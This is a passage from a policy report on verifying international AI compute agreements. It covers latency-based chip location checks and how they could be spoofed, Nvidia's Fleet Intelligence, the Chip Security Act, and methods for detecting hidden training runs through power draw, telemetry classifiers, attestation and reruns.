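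*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, claims that such a test could confirm that a chip is not in China. This is true only if the chip is close enough to a server outside China. If a server in Singapore receives a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km, and Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly twice as far away. But Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are also within 1,000 km, so the reply would not show that the chip was still in Singapore.

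Additional servers narrow the area where the chip could be. Each server's measurement limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. If two servers are 1,500 km apart and each places the chip within 1,000 km, the overlap is a strip 500 km across at its widest and about 1,300 km long. Extra servers also help because cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so a server may get a slow reply from a chip that is fairly close. Another server with a more direct connection would give a tighter limit.

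It is still hard to tell whether a chip has crossed a nearby border, because every millisecond of reply time that the operator cannot account for adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance from the server. Central Seoul is only about 50 km from North Korea, so a server there could rule out a move across the border only if the operator could account for all but half a millisecond of the reply time. Software delays on a busy machine may vary by more than that. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a secure enclosure for AI chips, points out that precision can be very high if the landmark is very close. Members could therefore put servers in the same city as a sensitive data centre, or even inside it, although they would then have to protect more servers from tampering.

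*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats converting delay into distance as an open technical problem. It suggests using information about the network to check the results, and supplementing or replacing the internet connection with satellite links if those links are secure and cheap enough.

### How owners could defeat the check

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could use private fibre and other fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. An unusually fast line will produce a false location if the operator assumes that signals move at the typical speed of internet traffic. The operator can prevent this by assuming the highest speed that physics allows, but the circles then become larger and the estimate less precise. In the 10-millisecond example, the limit would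 be 1,500 km for a signal that travels almost entirely by radio, at nearly 300,000 km per second.

Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that owners could easily route location messages through proxy networks. This is a good objection to systems that rely on a chip's internet address, but it is weaker against a timed challenge. A proxy in Singapore would have to forward the random number to the chip in China and wait for the signature to come back, which would delay the reply.

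Stolen keys are a more serious problem. If someone copied a chip's secret key, another device near the server could sign in the chip's place while the chip ran elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a hardware "fingerprint" that identifies the individual GPU. They report up to 100% accuracy in recognising GPUs they had measured before, but only in small-scale tests. CNAS says existing security features on chips need significant hardening to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A smuggler with thousands of chips would presumably need to extract thousands of keys, so key theft may matter less for commercial smuggling than for a state with its own laboratory.

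An attacker could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements without touching any chip. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of diversion, along with a registry that ties each chip to a site.

These checks don't work on a chip that is switched off or disconnected, so they give little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, where smugglers can divert them. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A chip on a market stall doesn't respond to location checks, and its buyer can keep it offline afterwards. The missing response is useful evidence only if a register shows that the chip should already have been running in an approved data centre.

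Estimates differ on when the method could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald say governments could introduce it in about a year, and report that developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Scher and Thiergart also rate it as highly feasible, but estimate two to four years. Their estimate is for agreements between states, which might require more of the system than an exporter's checks on its customers.

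### Other methods and their costs

Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks against five other ways to verify a chip's location, using their own judgement. Grunewald works at IAPS, which also published the 2024 paper.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Access to the site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | None | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| On-site inspection | High | Full | Labour, cost and possible replicas |
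| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Mainly for installation | Staged or computer-generated video |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Some | Staged or computer-generated video |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Some | Needs a register and secure places to receive chips |
| Delay-based location | High | None | Does not cover chips that are offline |

The video methods come partly from nuclear inspections. The IAEA monitors nuclear material without keeping inspectors on site by using cameras in housings that show if anyone has tampered with them. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, which would film anyone who interfered with it. In a live tour, an employee carries the camera and follows the auditor's instructions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which would be hard to fake with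 a prepared video. Auditors would need such unexpected requests because AI systems can now generate convincing video in real time. Even then, Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods below a physical visit.

In a random return request, the regulator picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Removing the chip should cause little disruption. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs each year because of faults. Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. But a flight from southern China to Singapore takes only about four hours, so an organised smuggler might bring back a single chip in time. Doing this repeatedly would be much harder, and officials could require owners to use an established courier whose records show where it collected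 the package.

Delay-based checks probably cost the least once a system covers many chips. Citing the 2024 IAPS work, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the low-level software on the chip, would cost under $1 million to develop, and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a network of a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, compared with the $40,000 assumed earlier for a chip and its share of a server. IAPS's own summary gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million in total to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years, which may assume a smaller network. Neither estimate includes the cost of investigators to follow up on failed checks.

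In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that a signal-based system was the cheapest of the methods under discussion in Congress, according to MIT Technology Review. The Argentine news site Infobae relays that report without giving CSET's figures. The conclusion is plausible because an automatic system costs little more to run when it checks more chips, while inspectors must travel to every site. In 2025 BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*.

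Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods. Delay-based checks could run continuously, and a failed check could lead to a video tour or a visit. They warn against relying too heavily on routine inspections of known facilities. The IAEA did so in the 1980s and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built the only publicly known large working system of this kind. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install it. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the software estimated location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The company expected to introduce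 it on its Blackwell chips, which have more security features, and was looking at ways to support the two older generations, Hopper and Ampere.

The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a tool for managing data centres, and owners use it to monitor the condition of their chips. The software collects data such as power use, temperature, configuration and network delay. Each of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has a digital certificate from the factory, as CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, explains. This certificate is used to sign the data, so the recipient can tell which chip they came from.

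In early November 2026 Nvidia made enrolment a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to be official partners. Partners get preferential access to chips, which was a strong incentive to enrol, but the software remained voluntary for everyone else. On 30 November Nvidia said it would also require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that they will have to provide information about where their chips are for US government audits.

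Accounts differ on who receives the data. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reported in November that the software did not by default require owners to share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government. A spokesperson had earlier said that regulators who wanted data would contact users directly. But CafeF reported in December that the software sends signed data to Nvidia's own verification server. The new requirement may have changed the arrangement, or the default may cover location but not the other measurements. The requirement's stated purpose is to supply data to American auditors, and the reported terms give no role to regulators in the countries where the chips are.

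Nvidia says that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs it had sold by late 2025, according to Jensen Huang's figures. The true share is probably lower, because Nvidia has sold many more chips in the year since. For comparison, the Atlantic Council cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 GPUs into China in 2024 alone.

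Coverage should grow as neoclouds comply, but the reported requirement does not apply to the large American cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI compute, or to chips designed by Google, AMD or Huawei. It would also be of little use against a buyer who never intended to run a cloud business. Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment in person after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

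### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks a legal requirement. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the bill calls for location verification by "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time it becomes law. It does not specify delay measurements.

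According to MIT Technology Review's account in Infobae, the bill would allow three kinds of evidence: inspections of facilities, sworn statements from companies, or a signal that reveals the chip's position when it connects. The magazine considers the signal the hardest to evade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that the other two options make the law workable for data centres deliberately kept off the internet. But a company that has smuggled chips can sign a false statement about them, so the law's effect would depend heavily on when the Commerce Department accepted such statements.

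Exporters would have to notify BIS if a chip turned up outside its authorised destination. Manufacturers would also have to pass on credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Nvidia has said that it is for officials to identify suspicious buyers, but under this duty the company could no longer leave the matter to them once it had such information.

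A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Commerce Department assess possible mechanisms, analyse their costs and develop incentives for the industry to adopt them. The assessment would include ways to verify whether someone had illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip. Verifying access could involve more than checking the chip's location.

The bill is one of three that congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defence package. According to Eastland, it is set to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but negotiators had not released the final text as of 4 December. If it became law, the bill would only help officials locate chips, not switch them off. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill next year that would prevent chips from operating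 without a licence.

### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill on 3 March 2026. It rejected mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that costly, unproven features could undermine trust in American chips (SIA 2026). CCIA, SIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have the industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluate the proposals before imposing any requirement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also called location technology potentially brittle and untested at scale.

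Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the bill's requirements with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was, in effect, "yes, of course we can do it". He added that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is workable.

Nvidia's own product is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection. Nvidia can require customers to install location software and says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so it can hardly call the basic idea infeasible. SIA's "untested" objection is stronger. Nvidia has shown that the software runs at ordinary customers' sites, but there is no public evidence of how it performs against an owner who tries to deceive it. The trade groups' request for independent testing is reasonable, although Congress could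 require the tests and set a deadline for adoption at the same time. The objection to "on-chip mechanisms" is weaker because the bill would let a company comply through inspections instead.

### What an allied system would add

Under Fleet Intelligence, an American company runs the servers and American officials conduct the audits. An ally that wanted to check chips on its own territory would depend on both. An accord could change who runs the servers, whose results count, and who sees the data.

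Each member could run landmark servers on its own territory and require every chip designer to support the same kind of challenge. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration include Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and the UAE, so the network could have servers near many of the data centres that worry American officials. At the upper estimate of $12.5 million a year, ten members would pay $1.25 million each, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

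With mutual recognition, each member would accept location checks made by another member's server. A cloud company with sites in Japan and the Netherlands could then install one system and follow one procedure. Members would first have to agree on technical details that determine who passes, such as how much processing time to subtract and how long a chip may go without responding before someone investigates. They would also have to trust each other's servers. Since whoever controls a server can falsify its results, members could require matching results from servers run by different members before accepting a chip's location.

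American policy offers a partial precedent. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS once required operators of foreign data centres seeking its "national" approval to be able to show that chips had not left the destination country, and it named delay-based verification as one possible method. Those operators had to satisfy only the United States, whereas under an accord American companies would have to give other members the same evidence about their own sites.

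Sharing the data would be the most sensitive part. Companies may not want competitors to know where they keep their chips, and governments may want to conceal military data centres. Delay measurements reveal less than GPS because they are imprecise, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that the chip need not send any other information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more private design, in which the chip contacts the server, possibly without identifying itself, and works out its own location. It could then issue a signed statement that it is in a permitted area, without saying where. This would show that a chip had not left the members' territory but would not match it to a particular site in the register, so members would have to decide whether every government needed to see the site or only that the chip was still in their territory.

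Even with complete access to location data, members would not know what the chips were doing. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU would pass a location check in either case. Infobae reports that Nvidia has asked buyers not to rent more than half of their computing capacity to Chinese companies, but a map of every chip would not show whether they complied. The power and temperature readings in Fleet Intelligence might show that a chip was busy, but members would need other records to identify the customer and the purpose of the work.

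## Checking what chips are used for

To check what a chip is computing, an inspector would ideally examine the code, data and model weights, but owners guard all three. A company could lose its most valuable asset if an inspector copied its weights.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness that would prove a state's compliance may also make that state less secure. Negative claims are also harder to prove. A developer can show that it ran a particular job by producing the records, but to show that it ran nothing else, it has to account for all of its chips all of the time.

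Some checks are much closer to being usable than others. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Seven monitor activity, six verify claims and seven enforce rules. Of the six verification mechanisms, Ansari considers only physical inspection deployable now. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip counting and proofs of training, are among the least mature. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table covers the mechanisms relevant to how chips are used.

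| Method | Input | Output | Who must be trusted | Untested | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, chip types, network layout | Computing power each customer bought | Cloud provider | Accuracy when someone cheats | Deployable now |
| Customer identity checks | Ownership details, stated purpose | Who is renting | Provider and the customer's papers | Matching customers across providers | Near-term |
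| Power monitoring | Readings from a site's meter | Rough scale and signs of training | Whoever controls the meter | Real sites running many jobs | Deployable now for coarse detection |
| Workload classification | Chip readings or electric current | Training, inference or other work | Whoever controls the readings | Clusters of thousands of chips | Deployable now if operators cooperate |
| Attestation | Signed report from a protected part of the chip | Which program ran | Chip designer | Full training runs, attackers with physical access | Needs research |
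| On-chip counting | Operations performed | Total FLOP | Chip designer and manufacturer | Nearly everything, for lack of prototypes | Needs research |
| Reruns and proofs of training | Snapshots of weights, data, code | Whether the declared work produced the model | The data centre that does the rerun | Secure, efficient protocols at frontier scale | Needs research |

### Cloud records and customer identity

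Cloud companies already have much of the information needed for a first check, because they use it for billing and fraud detection. They know which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are networked.

These records can be used to estimate the most computing a customer could have done. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. Under a proposal by Egan and Heim, which Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold. The provider would not have to look at the customer's code or data.

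Such warnings would work best for mid-sized customers. A developer that leases 100,000 chips passes 7 million chip-hours in about three days, whether it is training a model or serving one to the public. Every leading developer would therefore trigger the warning, and it would not show which of them were training.

A customer could also divide its work among ten providers, each of which would see only 700,000 chip-hours. To add these up, members would need a reliable way to recognise the same customer behind different subsidiaries. "Know your customer" rules, which banks already follow, would require providers to establish who owns a customer, who runs it and what it intends to do. Executive Order 14110 imposed identity checks on foreign customers of American providers, so members would have a precedent. Ansari considers the checks straightforward for a single provider but expects coordination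 between providers to be difficult. Neither kind of record covers a company that uses its own chips.

### Power and network measurements

A meter on the power supply covers both rented and privately used chips, and an inspector can install one without seeing any code. Large training runs use a lot of power for a long time. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kWh a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. But climate simulations and financial modelling can also keep a cluster busy for weeks, and in April Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors using power monitoring would mistake such work for training.

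Researchers have since begun to measure such errors, so far in simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the rhythm of training in a site's power demand. The chips in a large training run calculate together, then pause to exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Power falls by roughly 30% during each pause, so the whole site's demand rises and falls. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the researchers adapted a sonar method that tracks a changing signal in noisy data.

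In the simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows without training. There are 288 such windows in a day, so a compliant site would still cause about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence from a whole day reduced the rate to about one false alarm per thousand sites. Against the best disguise the team found, the method caught 87% of runs within a day. That disguise also required 93% more compute to reach the same result in a small training experiment. Most of the other 13% of runs would have escaped detection however long the verifier watched.

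These results depend on simulated power data, because the team had no measurements from a real multi-GPU site. The method also detects a regular schedule, which some permitted work, such as processing large batches of prompts, also has. Equipment that smooths a site's power demand to protect the electricity grid could hide that schedule even if the operator did not intend to cheat. The verifier would then need a meter closer to the chips.

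Power is much less useful for measuring how much computation took place. The relation looks simple:

energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

A power meter measures only the total power drawn, and the operator can change the energy used per operation, for example by using a different number format, so the same reading fits many different amounts of work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power reading would leave possible, as a fraction of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. Their measurements on Nvidia's A100 gave a worst-case limit of 1.16, which is above one because hidden work may use a faster format. They also found a schedule that could hide at least 0.41 of that capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 if the verifier could rerun the declared work and impose further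 restrictions.

If these fractions held for the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, a hidden run at 0.41 of peak capacity would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 days, as fast as an ordinary training run on the whole cluster. At 0.059 of peak capacity, it would take more than six months. A power meter is therefore far more informative when the verifier has other evidence about the declared work.

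Network measurements have a different problem, since most traffic during training stays inside the cluster. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead. Inspectors could confirm that groups of, say, 128 chips had fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. This would require physical access and some changes to existing equipment, but no access to code.

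### Telling training from other work

Workload classification uses software to recognise the kind of job from measurements such as power and memory use. The most common accuracy figure is 95%, which Ansari takes from work by Heim and colleagues. It describes classifiers that were trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset and identified AI training across ten model architectures. The operators were cooperative, with no reason to disguise their jobs. In April Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

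Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine readings, a second apart, from Nvidia's built-in monitoring software, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of the readings reveals a model's weights or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU types, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised 20 families of disguise for training and retrained the classifier. Accuracy averaged 95.2% on families the classifier had not been trained on, excluding those designed with inside knowledge of it. Detection rates for the excluded families ranged from 43% to 87%.

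The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second samples that contained no training. If the same rates applied to whole jobs, and 100 of 10,000 jobs were hidden training, the classifier would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 300 of the others. About three out of four investigations would then be into customers who had done nothing wrong.

The result also depends on who controls the readings. A cloud customer usually cannot alter the provider's monitoring software, so an honest provider can use the classifier on its customers now. A company that runs its own data centre could feed the verifier false readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would need protected hardware to work against such an operator.

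An external sensor avoids this weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their classifier used these recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. For three of these methods, the classifier detected at least 99% of the disguised training, even when it had no examples of the method being tested. For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, and an additional rule raised that to at least 98%.

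A classifier may still fail on ordinary work that its designers did not anticipate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new recordings from the same kind of chip. One caught every run in which training shared the chip with inference, but also mislabelled all the permitted prompt-reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt-reading, but missed the best-hidden run completely. A verifier could not have predicted which error to expect.

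Kimpson therefore reversed the approach by first recording the current while the chip does its declared work. A monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. In a test on one H200, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, although the chip was idle for most of that time. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips before sending anyone to investigate.

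This check depends on the first recording being complete and honest. If the verifier forgets to record a permitted task, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. If the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm later. In one experiment, training in about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid a later run. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording. They would also have to repeat it on several days, because a monitor based on a single session flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

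None of these tests involved more than eight GPUs working together, and Kimpson's used one small model. The tests also cover less than an accord would need. Permitted and forbidden training can look the same in power measurements, because the difference between them is the total compute used or the result of a safety test. Much recent training also consists largely of a model generating answers and then learning from them, so the same chips alternate between the two kinds of work.

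### Attestation and on-chip counting

A chip can provide more specific evidence by identifying the program it runs. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs support confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip processes data that even the machine's owner cannot read. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software has a valid signature and can then issue a signed report on what it has loaded. The verifier compares this report with the program the developer declared.

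In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test, left out a prohibited dataset or stayed below a compute threshold, without revealing its model. Scher and Thiergart see a use for it in model testing, because if the reports show the same weights during testing and deployment, the developer cannot have given the testers a safer model. That would be useful under O'Keefe's proposal, where the rules for a model depend on its test results.

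The obstacles are scale and security. Ansari reports that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Ansari's source predates Nvidia's newest products, and Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add the feature. Security may take longer to achieve. Intel's SGX, an earlier protected environment for ordinary processors, suffered a series of attacks that exploited physical or timing effects. An attestation also covers only the chips that provide one, so it does not show that other chips were idle.

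Counters on the chip would measure the same quantity that compute thresholds are based on. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory access and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software on the machine can access them. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined cheat. The alternatives are to add thousands of small security circuits to each chip or to put the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. Each small circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add about 0.5% to the H100's transistor count.

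None of this would help soon. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that development would take between 18 months and four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. A programme begun in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Another problem, according to Harack and colleagues, is that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Governments that did not make the chips would have to trust that the counter was accurate and that the designer had not added anything else.

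A counter would also have to track which operations trained the same model. A hundred chips that each performed 10^23 FLOP might have trained one model above the European threshold or a hundred small ones.

### From proofs of training to reruns

A verifier could avoid relying on the developer's chips by repeating part of the work elsewhere. This idea came from research on proofs of training, which are records that let an outsider confirm how a developer produced a model. In "proof-of-learning", which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used. A verifier then replays parts of the training to check whether one saved version leads to the next.

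Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied the idea to regulation. As Ansari describes it, software on the chips would save occasional snapshots of the model's weights and send fingerprints of them to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would collect logs from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's account of its training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied how a developer could prove which data went into a model. They suggest, among other things, that developers commit in advance to the random numbers they will use in training, so they cannot choose convenient ones afterwards.

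A purely mathematical proof would be better still, because nobody would have to rerun anything. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but Shavit considered them too inefficient for training at this scale. In their study of hidden compute, Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gong and colleagues that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little compute. Reruns remain more practical for large training runs, though Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient protocol to future work.

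### One training run from declaration to result

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on the example cluster of 10,000 chips for 30 days. The run will use 7.2 million chip-hours and, at 40% utilisation, perform just over 10^25 FLOP. A full check could have five steps.

1. **Declaration.** Before it starts, the developer reports the chips it will use, the expected compute, the training program and the random numbers. It also describes the data.
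2. **Fingerprints.** During the run, the developer saves the weights every hour and sends the verifier a hash of each snapshot. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the snapshot changes, and nobody can work out the weights from it. It therefore commits the developer to a particular record without revealing it. The 30 days produce 720 hourly segments.
3. **Random sample.** After the run, the verifier picks segments at random. If the developer falsified 5% of them, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment (1 − 0.95^60).
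4. **Rerun.** The developer sends the snapshots, data and code for those segments, in encrypted form, to a data centre that both sides trust. The centre checks that they match the hashes, then repeats each segment from its starting snapshot.
5. **Comparison.** The centre compares the weights it obtained with the developer's next snapshot. It tells the verifier only whether they agree.

Rerunning long segments takes a lot of computing time. Each hourly segment took 10,000 chip-hours, so a centre with 1,000 chips would need 25 days to repeat 60 of them. Six-minute segments would cut this to two and a half days without lowering the chance of detection, which depends on how many segments the verifier checks and not on how long they are. But the developer would then have to store 7,200 snapshots, and a snapshot of a large model can take up terabytes.

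The comparison needs a numerical tolerance because computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. Thousands of chips do not always add their results in the same order, and a smaller centre would have to divide the work differently. Two runs can therefore end with slightly different weights even when nobody has cheated. These differences tend to grow as training continues, which is another reason to use short segments.

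Honest developers will fail the check if the tolerance is too strict, but a loose tolerance may let a developer pass off different work as the declared run. The parties could avoid this problem by making the computation deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result, though this can slow the chips down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses deterministic replication for inference, which is simpler to repeat than training.

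A successful rerun confirms that the declared work took place. The verifier must still rule out other work on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the developer shows that the chip-hours left over are too few for a violation:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − verified chip-hours

If the verifier could confirm 6.9 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours, the other 300,000 would be enough for a training run of about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is far below the 10^26 at which Belfield's rules would begin, so the verifier could stop checking. Under the MIRI draft, a run of that size needs advance approval, so the verifier would have to continue. A stricter limit on training therefore requires a much more complete check.

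An account of chip-hours can also miss a second program. The declared run used 40% of the cluster's peak capacity, and another program might use some of the rest while the account showed every chip as busy. To look for it, the verifier would need power or current measurements, which work better with records of the declared run.

### The Oxford and Baker schemes

An Oxford-led project by Harack and colleagues combines several of these steps in a scheme for rival states. The developer's data centre produces hashes of all its code and data. A neutral data centre, which the parties build and guard together, later receives the real data and checks it against the hashes and the rules. The verifier may also submit secret tests to the neutral centre, so the developer cannot prepare for them.

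The scheme has two versions. One uses the confidential computing already available on leading chips to produce the hashes. The other does not change the chips but adds new equipment to the network to record everything that goes in and out. This equipment does not need the most advanced chips, so the parties could make it together in an older factory and inspect it more easily. They could also use both versions at once, so a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems.

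The Oxford group judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. It suggests that external equipment might take as little as several months to design, build and install. That seems optimistic, because the group also says in the same report that the difficulty, cost and timing of the network version are largely unknown. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has since outlined a gateway that would hash and timestamp all traffic to and from a cluster, but only as a schematic design. The neutral data centre is also at an early stage. Harack and colleagues list a plan for building one as research still to be done, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

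Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One is on the chip, and the others rely on equipment outside it or on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The methods include network taps, partial reruns of computations and compute accounting with physical sensors. Each method covers gaps in the others. Someone who steals a chip's secret key can forge its reports, but sensors can still measure the current in its power cable, and an engineer can still tell an inspector about a secret project.

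### What allies could use first

Allies could begin with rented chips. Cloud companies could report large customers and run a classifier on data they already collect about those customers' jobs. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gathers some of the same readings, including power and temperature, so some members might not need a new system. These checks would catch a customer that lied about its work, but not a provider that helped it lie. That gap would be serious with a rival state, but among allies, a member government can fine or prosecute the provider, which would be risking a large business to protect one customer.

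Developers that run their own data centres would need closer checks, because they control both the work and the readings used to check it. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for immature technology. An allied inspector might attach probes to a random sample of chips, watch the reference recordings being made and examine the job records on site. Gargiulo and Kulp say such probes would probably require continuous on-site monitoring, so treaty members might reserve them for the largest clusters.

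Reruns may also be possible sooner among allies, since they would not have to build a neutral data centre first. A developer could send its snapshots to a secure centre run by its own government, which could already demand them by law. Other members could choose the segments at random and observe the procedure without seeing the weights. They would have to trust the host government not to falsify the result, which they might do for a commercial model but would have less reason to do for a national champion that the host wanted to protect.

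Weaker proof would not make on-chip counting available sooner, because the delay comes from designing and replacing chips. It would also be of little use for a member's own military systems, where the government would be regulating itself and have the strongest reasons to keep inspectors out. If members exempted military clusters, they would have to limit the size of those clusters or separate them from commercial ones. Otherwise a company could train a model on exempt chips and leave no record that other members could check.

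## Limits and licences enforced by the chip

The checks described so far only produce evidence. Officials still have to read it, decide that an operator has broken a rule, and act. By then the training run may be over, since the example cluster of 10,000 chips needs only 29 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Some engineers therefore want chips that cannot do certain work without permission.

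Limits enforced by the chip would matter most where inspectors and courts cannot act, such as after smugglers take chips outside members' territory. Nothing in wide use today would stop those chips from working, since Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can report where chips are but has no reported ability to switch them off.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a small signed file that permits a limited amount of work. The chip needs no constant network connection, because someone can bring it the next licence on a storage device. A stolen chip stops working when its licence runs out, unless someone renews it. An ordinary remote off-switch has to receive a signal, so whoever holds a stolen chip can prevent the shutdown by keeping the chip disconnected.

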